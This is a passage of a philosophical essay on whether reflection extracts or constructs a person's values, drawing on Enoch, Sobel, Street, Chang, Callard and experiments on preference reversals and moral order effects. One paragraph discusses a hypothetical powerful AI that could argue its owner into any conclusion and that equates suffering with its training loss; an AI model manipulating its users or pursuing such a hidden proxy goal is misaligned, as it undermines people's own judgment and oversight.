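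It is also unclear why attitudes about procedure should take priority over all the others. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants not to want it, but both are desires. And if her attitudes about procedure are decisive, she can't be wrong about them, which was the fault of the simple relativism. Suppose the hospital evaluator favours a method that turns out to give closeness no weight. She might reasonably doubt the method for that reason. A subjectivist could let her change methods whenever she disliked the conclusion one was leading to, but the result would then depend on what she noticed and when.

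The remaining possibility is to use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized. Taken literally, this is circular, because it doesn't specify how to idealize her. It could instead mean that a procedure is right if she would approve of it after going through it, but far too many procedures would pass that test. Brainwashing would pass, because a competent brainwasher would make his victims approve of it. Irene also approves of whichever order of afternoons she has just been through.

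If a procedure's output is supposed to define what is valuable for someone, adding more checks doesn't obviously help, because wherever the procedure stops, a longer one might have caught a mistake. Suppose ten copies of the evaluator think for a thousand years, and none may take a step unless ten further copies would accept it after another thousand years. A hundred copies and a million years would seem safer, and someone should presumably check the checkers. In practice, people stop when they run out of time, and a process that improves on their present judgment may be all they need.

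Of these options, the appeal to actual attitudes seems the easiest to defend. But it gives a definite answer only if a person's attitudes about reflection already agree with each other well enough to determine one, and Irene's may not.

### Insight and manipulation

Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist discovers that it would convert her too. If she read it, she would say afterwards that it had opened her eyes, but for now she regards it as a kind of brainwashing. A procedure that requires full information would make her read it.

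Pleasure raises the same difficulty. If everyone who spent time in a bliss-producing machine came to think that such time was the best thing in life, they might have become addicts, or they might have learned how good an experience can be. We couldn't tell which from their enthusiasm, because we would expect it in either case.

One test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could convince his audience of anything gives them little reason to believe what he says. The novel passes the test because it works only through its particular message. But people's attachments to their home towns and families fail it, since they would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere, and nobody calls that manipulation.

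The test also loses its usual justification. If the orator persuades people that two plus two is five, they are wrong by a standard independent of him. People distrust his methods because they would work equally well for true and false claims. A subjectivist can't give this reason for basic values, since on her view there is no independent truth for the orator to ignore. She can still object to lying, exhaustion or any other influence on the listener's judgment that the listener already rejects. That covers many real cases of manipulation, but not novel ones.

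A similar problem arises in an online discussion about a person who owns an extremely powerful, obedient AI system. She suspects that it could argue her into several different answers to the same philosophical question, even if it told her only what it believed. When she asks it about ethics, it replies that all that matters is minimizing suffering, but by "suffering" it means roughly training loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. She stops asking questions because she is afraid it will persuade her.

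An evaluator could ask the system to predict what she would conclude if she were somewhat smarter and had more time. If the conclusion depended on where she started, the system would have to explain how and why. This seems more useful than a single recommendation because she would learn whether there was a stable answer. But the smarter version of her that the system imagined would be as open to persuasion as she is, and one participant doubted that they were a good enough starting point for such a prediction.

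Another idea is to simulate thousands of varied civilizations and see where their philosophy leads. Nobody would read their arguments at first, in case some were dangerously persuasive. Simple programs would count how many civilizations believed they had solved ethics, how many different solutions they reached, and which kinds of civilization favoured which solution. A critic asked why someone who trusted an AI system to pick out good reasoning wouldn't also trust it to do the reasoning. The reply was that counting requires much less trust, which seems right. But if 60% of the civilizations ended with one answer and 40% with another, the majority might have the better argument or just one that spreads more easily.

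### Whether subjectivists have any reason to idealize

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, makes a more basic objection. Subjectivists, who think that value depends on people's responses, have an obvious reason to look at the responses people actually have. Those often give absurd results, as when a woman longs to marry a man who would make her miserable. Idealized responses give better results, but Enoch argues that subjectivism itself provides no good reason to prefer them.

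His main comparison is with a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch is more likely to show the right time. If it were noon because the watch showed noon, this reason for charging the battery would disappear. Improving a person's judgment likewise makes sense if there is a truth about value that doesn't depend on her judgment, which subjectivists deny.

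Subjectivists could reply that idealized desires match our considered opinions about what is good for people. Enoch answers that many theories could match those opinions, so a theory needs further support. Subjectivists could also point out that people already trust informed, calm desires more. Enoch thinks people do so because they implicitly assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are values to track.

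He does allow subjectivists one reply, which is to say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a revised idea of value that keeps most of our habits of reflection. Sobel notes that many prominent subjectivists already present their theories in this spirit, so this is a large concession.

Sobel thinks Enoch missed another reason to idealize, which is that it tells a person what her options would really be like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. They don't need to know or care which flavour she will prefer. The facts they have to get right are about how each flavour tastes to her, not which one she ought to like.

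The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described this ideal as a "perfect forecast". Sobel argues that without one, a person in a sense desires something she has falsely imagined. If she knows what an option is like and still wants it, she wants the option itself. He thinks such informed desires are still her own. Visitors to a town, for example, ask locals where to eat without worrying that the preferences they form will be someone else's.

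This seems a good answer to the charge that subjectivists have no reason to idealize, but it justifies less idealization than most proposals need. A perfect forecast would correct Alfred and probably Denny. It might not correct Francene, who may know exactly what a week in each city is like and still have circular preferences among them, or Harriet, who may have a very accurate idea of how her colleague would suffer.

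One might also object that the ice cream taster all along wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so the test only informs her about means. Sobel replies that Enoch can't raise this objection, because Enoch thinks that favouring basic desires over others needs a justification just as much as idealizing does. Others can still raise it, and it matters for the hospital case because Irene has no further aim, like enjoyment, that she could use to decide how to trade closeness against waiting time.

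Perfect forecasts may also be impossible. Sobel, among other philosophers, raised this problem with the example of a first kiss. Someone who has kissed many people can't experience another kiss the way someone who had never kissed anyone would. Similarly, a hospital nurse who has seen hundreds of deaths can't see one the way a newly bereaved daughter does.

The ice cream test also suggests a way to think about Irene. Suppose a taster always preferred the flavour she had tried last, however carefully the testers cleaned her palate. The testers might eventually, and reasonably, conclude that she had no favourite.

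*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder to Sobel, starts by observing that philosophers who base value on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Some philosophers have defended idealization by comparing value to colour. Even if a tomato is red because of how it looks to people, it makes sense to look at it in good light. The comparison shows that a property can depend on responses under special conditions. But people agree fairly well about what good light is, and much less about whether grief is a good condition for judging the importance of families.

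### Values that people choose or grow into

Suppose a person had all the information she could want and accepted the rule that she should do whatever she would do with full information. The rule wouldn't help her decide, because she would already be in the situation it describes and would still have to choose. On some accounts of value, this choice is unavoidable and partly makes her who she is.

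The philosopher Sharon Street's constructivism is the closest of these accounts to the extraction view. According to Street, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own evaluative judgments combined with the facts, and nothing outside those judgments could show that they were wrong as a whole. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, might have reason to torture them. A person can fail to see what her judgments imply, and a computer could help her see it. If Ruth's judgments imply a weight of 0.5, then 0.5 is correct for her, even on a day when grief makes her say 1.5. If Irene's judgments don't imply a weight, there seems to be no fact for a computer to find.

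The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par." Suppose the evaluator thinks that neither hospital plan is better. If the plans were exactly equal, cutting a minute from the waiting times in plan A would make it better. If she still thinks that neither is better after this change, she didn't judge them to be exactly equal. When the reasons for each option don't settle the matter, Chang thinks a person can commit herself to one of them, and her commitment can give her a reason that she didn't have before.

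Irene might in this way commit herself to running a hospital where nobody dies far from their family, and she would then give closeness a high weight. A computer might have predicted this commitment, but if she had never made it, it is hard to see how the prediction could have given her a reason to weight closeness highly. Parity is one explanation of the evaluator's judgments about the extra minute, but Ruth might make the same judgments because she is unsure of a weight that she does have.

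Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that can make it seem impossible for a person to create her own values. If a new value follows from the values she already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to. If it doesn't follow, it came about by accident or through somebody else's influence, and she didn't create it.

Suppose someone values an end and learns that something she hates is the only means to it. She might come to value the means, but she might equally give up the end. If she values the end more than she hates the means, coming to value the means follows from what she already cared about. If her existing values favour neither course, the change looks like a whim. Appealing to her approval of her own attitudes doesn't resolve the dilemma, because she can only approve of something on the basis of values she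 has.

These alternatives closely match two descriptions of what a computer does for the evaluator, that it finds what follows from her attitudes or that it supplies something from outside them. Callard thinks these alternatives leave out aspiration, the gradual work of learning to value something. A person takes classes, imitates people she admires, and practises without yet knowing what getting it right would be. She is guided by the person she is trying to become. Her earlier desires cause her to change in the ordinary way, but the values she is trying to acquire set the standard by which those desires succeed or fail.

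Callard contrasts this with the philosopher Jean Hampton's story of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and eventually left Wall Street for clown school. He had always known what he wanted and had to resist pressure from other people. Aspirants depend on other people much more, because they need teachers and friends who already care about the things they are learning to care about.

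An AI assistant could presumably be one of those teachers. It would help an evaluator towards a value that it neither found in her nor simply imposed, since she would do much of the work herself. But Callard's account doesn't provide a way to choose among possible future selves. Irene could aspire to be someone who puts families first, or someone who never lets a vivid case distract her from the numbers, and in either case she could look back and make sense of how she got there.

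If choice goes this deep, even a perfectly executed idealization might not bind anyone. The philosopher who gave the eight cases describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. But the friend could reject that self, along with whatever in him would lead to it. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

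One worry about this freedom is that a choice governed by no standard looks arbitrary, like picking one of two identical tins off a shelf. Irene's case does seem different, in that she would care which weight she ended up with. But this only describes the difference, and anyone who thinks that choice can create values still has to explain it.

### Values outside the person

Realists offer a different account of how computation could supply a value the evaluator lacked. If some things matter regardless of what anyone thinks, computation might reveal a truth about value that was in none of her attitudes, even one she would never have reached by reflection.

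People's differing tastes may seem to count against realism. Kirwin argues that they don't, and compares values to the contents of a professor's study. A janitor who walks in notices a banana skin among the waste paper. The professor sees that someone has disturbed his papers, a botanist sees a rare orchid, and a private detective sees a possible crime scene. All of these things are in the room. Who notices which depends on what each of them has learned to see. (A student who saw tiny pink elephants among the plants would have no such excuse.)

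In the same way, Kirwin suggests, people can see different values that are really there. One person hears what is good in classical music, and another hears what is good in the blues. Someone can also learn to hear what she has been missing. If she is keenly aware of how short life is, a friend who knows this might play her a slow movement by Beethoven that expresses gratitude for being alive, and point out the passages that move him.

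On this account, the afternoon with the daughter may have taught Irene something true about dying alone, and an AI system could do for her what the friend did with Beethoven. Kirwin seems to succeed in showing that realists can accept people's differences, but she doesn't argue for realism itself.

But the system would need a reliable way to learn the truth about value. A musical friend got his ability by listening to music, and other listeners who share it can confirm what he hears. It is harder to explain how a computer could learn of a value that no person had yet recognized. If values have no effect on the physical world, it would be a remarkable coincidence for AI training or human evolution to produce true beliefs about them.

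Some realists answer that mathematics raises the same puzzle, since numbers don't affect anything physical either. Others say that the lack of an explanation is only weak evidence against realism, because people may not yet be clever enough to find one. This is a good reason to keep an open mind, but a developer would still have to trust a process that nobody can describe. In mathematics a system can write out a proof for others to check, but nobody knows what a comparable proof about how much weight closeness should have would look like.

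Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses the closely related question of whether people need to understand how philosophical reasoning works before they can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future. It also discusses whether these systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their ability in mathematics and programming. If it does, a system could look impressive on every question with a checkable answer and still give poor guidance about value.

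Even a reliable method might not produce a number. Kirwin believes that there are many kinds of value and that some comparisons between them have no determinate answer, though she thinks many others do. The third weight is a comparison of this sort. A realist could therefore say that Irene would be wrong to give closeness no weight, but that neither 0.5 nor 1.5 would be a mistake.

### Agreement without a single answer

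Probably the best reply to the construction view is that idealization may not need a unique procedure. Perhaps nearly all reasonable procedures would lead a person to roughly the same values if they ran for long enough. What she read first and how many copies of her took part would then matter little. The extraction view would have a good claim to be true of her, since her present attitudes would fix the result almost regardless of the procedure. The arguments about circularity don't show that different procedures must disagree.

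Agreement among the procedures would be weaker evidence of a person's true values if they all shared a fault. For example, an idea might be so infectious that every version of the person adopted it, however carefully each one tried to avoid it. An observer could not distinguish this from convergence on her true values.

If only most of the procedures agree, the result depends on a count, and the count can depend on how finely the procedures are divided. Suppose seven of ten procedures favour plan B and three favour plan A. If someone replaces each of those three with five versions that differ only in length, fifteen procedures favour plan A and seven favour plan B, though nothing about the evaluator has changed. A majority is therefore meaningful only if there is some reason to treat the listed procedures as separate and equally good, and that reason would have to come from one of the sources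 that raised problems earlier.

A person might still bet that careful reflection always leads to the same place. If it does, she loses something by sticking to her present opinions. If it leads to many different places, the argument goes, none is better than another and she has lost nothing by reflecting. This is persuasive for Irene, who has no settled weight to protect. It is less persuasive for someone with firm convictions, who could abandon something she thinks worth fighting for because of how a somewhat arbitrary process happened to go. She might prefer a cautious procedure that works out the details of her values but leaves her main commitments alone.

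Unanimity avoids the problem of counting, although someone still has to decide which procedures to admit. Unanimity on only part of a question can also be useful. For example, people who can't agree on a voting system can still all reject one under which everybody would lose badly. Similarly, even if a person's idealized selves differed greatly, probably none of them would want to devote her life to eating bricks.

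Suppose the hospital received a plan D that scored 5 for lives saved, 3 for waiting time and 0 for closeness. Its total would be 13, against 24 for plan A and at least 17 for plan B, as long as the weight of closeness wasn't negative. If Irene chose plan D because she was exhausted, her choice would still be a mistake under every set of values she could reasonably come to hold, and a computer could identify the mistake without knowing which set she would choose.

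## Experiments on people who reflect on their own judgments

Experiments can help show whether careful reflection leads a person to one judgment or to several. Without help from AI systems, researchers have shown people conflicts between their own choices, put moral questions to them in different orders, and brought strangers together to argue about policy. Few set out to compare the extraction view with the construction view, but their results are relevant to both.

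### What to look for

If a person already has a judgment, she should reach it from different starting points and through different orders of reflection. The judgment should last, and arbitrary cues such as a random number shouldn't change it. Suppose a hospital evaluator gives closeness to family a weight of about 1 whether she meets the patients' families before or after she sees the mortality figures, and gives the same weight a month later. The natural explanation is that she is reporting a weight she already had.

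Other explanations are possible. People can also agree because the same thing persuaded them all. If every evaluator hears the same moving account of a lonely death, they may all end up at 1.5 wherever they began. A judgment may also last only because the person remembers what she said and wants to be consistent.

Changing answers can also mislead. Someone who firmly prefers plan B but ticks the wrong box one time in five will contradict herself in 32% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A judgment might fade because she has forgotten good reasons for it. Calling a cue arbitrary is a normative assumption. Nearly everyone would agree that a random number is arbitrary, but an afternoon with a dying patient's daughter is harder to classify.

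Experiments of this kind can show how often real people's answers stay the same, and on which questions. No such experiment could distinguish Ruth from Irene, because their answers match in every setting.

### Finding mistakes in one's own choices

In 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. The economist Maurice Allais had devised a pair of choices that tempts people to break that rule. In one version, the prize depends on a ticket numbered from 1 to 100.

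| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Allais's problem asks people to choose between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D, each with 100 tickets. Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C because D offers a much larger prize at almost the same odds. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore the tickets on which their two options pay the same. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D, so anyone who picks A over B should also pick C over D. Savage convinced himself that his own choices had been an error. *Savage's response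 to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) analyses the formal structure of his reasoning.

Other people don't reliably follow his example. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, gave 147 people choices of this type, with real incentives, and tested whether arguments for the sure-thing principle would bring their choices into line with it. Overall, the arguments didn't, but they did make the violations more systematic, in the direction Allais had defended. Perhaps some of these people discovered by reflecting that they care about certainty. That would favour the extraction view, although the preference they discovered would violate Savage's theory.

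People may also break rules that they accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) looked for such cases among 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first offered each person a set of rules that could make choices for her. Under the transitivity rule, for example, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. If she turned the rule down, she would make that choice herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give her C over A, to check that people weren't just agreeing to everything. About 85% accepted a typical rule, and about 10% accepted its opposite.

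Everyone then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations of the rules. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. They broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules they had turned down 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last stage, each person saw on a screen the conflicts between her choices and her rules. She might have picked a 20% chance of $10 from a set of three lotteries, but picked a 40% chance of $6 when only those two were on offer. Those choices break the rule that removing an option she didn't pick shouldn't change her choice. She could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was, and any of these decisions could determine her pay.

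| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore unwanted options | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that two lotteries share, even if that part changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Choose the same way after mixing both lotteries with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
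| Take the lottery with better chances of more money at every level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and let the conflict stand in 37%. The last rule in the table accounts for two fifths of the conflicts, and weighting each rule equally would raise the 47% to about 57%. In conflicts with one of the opposite rules, people were more likely to drop the rule (35%) than to change their choices (20%).

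This is good evidence that people can recognize some of their choices as mistakes by standards they already accept, but it doesn't show that they had a settled preference between the lotteries. The person in the example could become consistent by taking the $10 lottery both times or the $6 lottery both times, and the rule doesn't determine which. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their experiment wasn't designed to show whether people became more or less cautious when they revised. Similarly, a hospital evaluator who gets a weight of 0.5 by one method and 1.5 by another may agree at once that they can't both be right without having any idea which is.

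Some people may use the rules to make up their minds. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported changing all of them to follow it.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure for a decision with larger, though hypothetical, stakes. They asked 596 Cornell students how they would invest for retirement, describing the same choice in different ways. They then pointed out answers that conflicted with the standard theory of choice over time and under risk, and let the students reconsider. On average, the reconsidered answers fitted the theory's rules better than the original ones, except for the rule involving a counterfactual reference point (a comparison with something that might have happened). Benjamin and colleagues regard the reconsidered answers as a better measure of the preferences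 that should matter for advice or policy. That seems reasonable for students who had missed that two descriptions meant the same thing, but it is the researchers' judgment, and the answers alone can't establish it.

### How well the corrections hold up

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. They reproduced the published figures, then gave people and rules more equal weight and examined each rule separately. People changed their choices to fit the real rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, the one about unwanted options and the one about A, B and C.

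The other violations may still have been mistakes. One rule was to choose the same way twice. Hardly anyone accepted its opposite, so the opposite produced only seven conflicts, far too few for a useful comparison. People corrected 79% of their conflicts with the rule itself, one of the clearest patterns in the experiment.

Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans that tested only the rule about unwanted options. People who had accepted and broken the rule changed their choices to fit it 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. The effect was real but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the same calculation gives 71% and 17%. Some online participants can't have understood the rules or paid much attention to them. Since 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, at least 29% must have accepted both.

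The evidence is weakest for the rule about mixing in a third lottery, which economists call independence and is closely related to Savage's principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it online with 500 people. In 31% of conflicts they changed their choices to fit independence, and in 31% to fit its opposite. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices (36%) as to drop the rule (17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). If reflection revealed a commitment to independence that everyone shares, we would expect more reflective people to side with it more often, though this correlation could have other causes.

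*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, a 2026 working paper, contrasts these results with those of Humphrey and Kruse, whose participants often maintained that their choices were reasonable. It also reports a criticism that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method may overstate how much authority the rules have for people.

An unresolved conflict is hard to interpret. Nine in ten people accepted the rule about taking better chances of more money, yet they left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. It is unlikely that they wanted worse chances. Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules about mixtures and probabilities are too complicated for people to recognize a violation even when someone points it out. They also suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it. A person who rejects a rule has a judgment about it, whereas a person who can't follow its implications needs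 help with the reasoning. Tiredness may also have contributed. In a version of the experiment where turning down a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

### The inner rational agent

Economists usually judge a policy by how far it gives people what they prefer. This standard is hard to apply when people's preferences change with the context. A common solution is to treat the changes as mistakes and work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this "purification" relies on a strange model of a person, in which a rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a psychological outer layer that distorts its choices. Irving and Askell quote Sugden's remark about a "psychological shell", which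 expresses the same objection.

The objection is easiest to see when nobody has reasoned badly. Suppose a hospital evaluator tends to prefer whichever plan she reads first. The order has nothing to do with patients, but she has to read one plan first. She may have no false beliefs and draw no invalid conclusions, so it isn't clear that better reasoning would give her a preference that the order didn't affect. Anyone who says it would is assuming that she already had a steadier preference.

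The critique makes claims about psychology, evidence and policy. The psychological claim is that nothing in the mind corresponds to the inner agent. Someone who doubts this could still accept that economists have little evidence of what purified preferences would be, or that governments should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy preferences that experts have inferred. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had questioned their critique, and acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

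Defenders of purification usually answer that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this answer by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying someone's preferences means making them coherent, which doesn't require imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. This seems to remove the strange psychology, but it also makes the result less definite, since Francene could make her preferences among three cities coherent by dropping any one of those preferences.

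*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result built on four assumptions that economists use when they define welfare. The two that matter most here are that a person's true preferences don't depend on context and that consumers are sovereign. According to the paper, approaches differ mainly in which of these two they use to get from behaviour to true preferences. Irene's case shows why an economist might have to choose between them. She sincerely gives a weight of 0.5 in one setting and 1.5 in another, so an economist who insists on a single weight must overrule her in at least one of them.

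### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that consistent answers reveal settled preferences free of distortion. In six experiments, arbitrary numbers, some of them from people's own social security numbers, strongly influenced how much people first said familiar products and simple experiences were worth to them. But their later answers were sensible relative to the first, with higher values for larger amounts or better quality.

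Two shoppers might see different random numbers, after which one offers $10 for a box of chocolates and the other offers $20. For a box twice the size, they offer $18 and $36. A researcher would find no contradictions within either shopper's prices, and could see how much the prices depended on the random number only by comparing the two shoppers.

Ariely and colleagues report that experience with a product didn't reduce the effect, that markets don't necessarily reduce it, and that it isn't limited to cash prices. They conclude that demand curves needn't reveal people's true preferences in any sense that should matter for judging their welfare. *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, a short account from the MIT Media Lab, describes a proposed mechanism in which preferences are malleable until a person's initial decision "imprints" them, after which they are largely fixed. If this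 is right, a judgment that lasts for years could have started by accident.

In these experiments people did seem to know which of two things was better, and what they lacked was a fixed idea of how much each was worth. Even the direction can be uncertain for unusual experiences. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report three studies in which some people couldn't tell whether an experience was good or bad even after trying a sample of it. (The title refers to the boy in Mark Twain's novel who convinces his friends that painting a fence is a treat.)

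The third weight in the hospital case resembles a price. The evaluator can be certain that more closeness is better than less and still have no idea how many points of waiting time it is worth. She might settle on a higher figure if she is first asked whether she would give up three points than if she is first asked about half a point. All her later comparisons could then be consistent with whichever figure she chose.

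Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions with a paper survey that secretly changed after people had filled it in. It covered general principles as well as moral controversies then in the news. On some items, participants saw the opposite of the view they had given moments earlier, and the researchers recorded whether they would endorse it and argue for it. The Choice Blindness Lab, the group behind the survey, says the method can manipulate people's moral and political attitudes, and that people who get false feedback about a past choice later change their preferences to match the feedback.

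A single accepted reversal is weak evidence, because the person might have read carelessly or felt awkward about objecting. It is harder to explain a person's defense of the reversed view that way, though most people can think of an argument for a position they don't hold. The later changes in preference are stronger evidence, because they suggest that people partly work out what they think from what they believe they have already said. An evaluator who relies on a summary of her earlier answers could therefore adopt whatever weight the summary gives, even if the summary is wrong.

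### Moral philosophers and the order of questions

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of a series of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups, despite the philosophers' training in moral reasoning. Some scenarios concerned the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, some the difference between acting and failing to act, and some whether bad luck can make a person more blameworthy.

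The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for anyone aiming at reflective equilibrium. A philosopher who happened to see one case first might adopt a principle that supports her reaction to it, then use the principle to correct her reactions to later cases. Her final views would fully agree with one another, but she could have reached different views if she had seen another case first.

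In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later tested philosophers and other academics on the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley, and a version of the "Asian disease" scenario, which describes the same medical outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. The order and wording of the scenarios influenced philosophers no less than other academics. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to think about different versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, didn't reduce these effects. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed that order influences philosophers.

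These results count against the idea that ordinary care and expertise are enough to reach a settled judgment. But the researchers compared groups, so the results don't show how many people the order affects. Suppose 60% of people approve of an action when one case comes first and 50% approve when another does. Perhaps only 10% would have answered differently in the other order, and the other 90% have firm views. At the other extreme, 90% might have answered differently, with 50% switching from approval to disapproval and 40% switching the other way. Both possibilities produce the same approval rates. To tell them apart, researchers would have to question the same people in both orders, and people might remember their first answers.

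The forced delay was also a much weaker treatment than the reflection that idealization proposals describe. A few minutes alone with a scenario may not change the mind of someone who would change it after a month of argument. Still, a longer process would involve many more choices about what to consider first, and such choices are the source of Carlsmith's worry about path dependence.

### Reasoning that brings people together

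Some exercises move people in the same direction. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that we choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing our place in society. For example, suppose a doctor can save either one patient or nine others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten would have a 0.9 probability of surviving if the doctor saved the nine, and 0.1 if she saved the one.

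*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People who first imagined themselves behind the veil of ignorance then made more utilitarian choices, ones that do more good in total. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars, and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues found that anchoring, thinking about probabilities and simply taking other people's perspectives couldn't explain the effect, which they attribute to impartial thinking.

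The participants may have cared about impartiality already and needed a reminder. But the exercise contains a moral premise, that we should decide as if we had an equal chance of being each person affected. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice one person for nine could object that this premise leaves out what troubles her. If she goes along with the exercise and changes her mind, she may have learned what her own values imply or adopted a new value.

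A study from the COVID-19 pandemic seems at first to support extraction more strongly, because people with opposed interests came to agree. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people how hospitals should allocate scarce ventilators. Older participants opposed giving priority to the young. When asked what policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older, they favored it, and the self-serving difference between older and younger participants disappeared. The first study had 414 participants, and a second study with 1,276 repeated the result.

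The older participants may well have already believed that their own age shouldn't influence the answer, in which case the exercise helped them apply a standard they already had. Their agreement with the younger participants is only limited evidence of this. Everyone is told to ignore their age, which is the one difference between the groups, so their answers would tend to converge whether or not they had ever accepted that standard. It would be more informative to ask the older participants later, without the veil, which of their two answers they stood by.

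Discussion with other people is a less controlled form of reflection, since nobody decides in advance which argument will win. The organizers of America in One Room brought together more than 500 randomly selected US voters to discuss five major issues over a weekend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues examined the event's effect on partisan division in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which helps run these events, says that three such national experiments have reduced polarization and that many participants changed their opinions dramatically.

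The changes of opinion may not have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site of the Hoover Institution, says that participants were more likely to moderate their attitudes in the short run, and one of its discussion questions presupposes that they ultimately returned to their old views. But Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compared participants with a control group about a year later and found significant differences in how the two groups intended to vote and how they actually voted. They attribute these differences to greater engagement with politics, which the weekend had stimulated.

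How long an opinion lasts depends partly on what the person hears next, so persistence is a fairly poor test for political views, which other people are always trying to change. If people did go back to their old opinions after the weekend, a defender of extraction could say that those opinions were their own and that they had only briefly been talked out of them. But they might equally have learned over the weekend what they would think when well informed, then forgotten the arguments and gone home to friends and news that reinforced the old view.

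### Answers people find and answers they make

People seem most clearly to be finding an answer when they judge whether two simple choices are consistent. Most don't need to be told that preferring A to B on one screen and B to A on the next calls for a correction, and hardly anyone defends the opposite rule after seeing it applied. The computation is small, and people can check it. Recursive evaluation should be able to help by showing evaluators contradictions too scattered for them to notice.

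Bias in one's own favour may be similar. Someone can discover that her own age biased her answer about hospital policy, but only if she already thinks the policy shouldn't depend on her age. An experimenter can ask whether she thinks so before showing her the result.

After reflecting on the independence axiom and Allais's lotteries, some people correct their choices, some defend them, and many do neither. Those who defend their choices may have a settled preference for certainty, so the disagreement doesn't show that each person made up an answer. It does mean that a system shouldn't correct everyone's choices merely because a theory of rationality requires it.

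Questions about how much something is worth look most like cases where people make a judgment rather than find one they already had. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) say in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers take a middle position between existing and constructed preferences, in which people construct preferences while something is new to them. On that view, a nurse who has weighed closeness against waiting time for twenty years might have a stable rate for trading one against the other, while an administrator facing the question for the first time would not. The later finding that experience didn't reduce the effect of anchors is a reason to be less confident about the nurse. Even if her rate is stable, she may have acquired it from the first ward she worked on.

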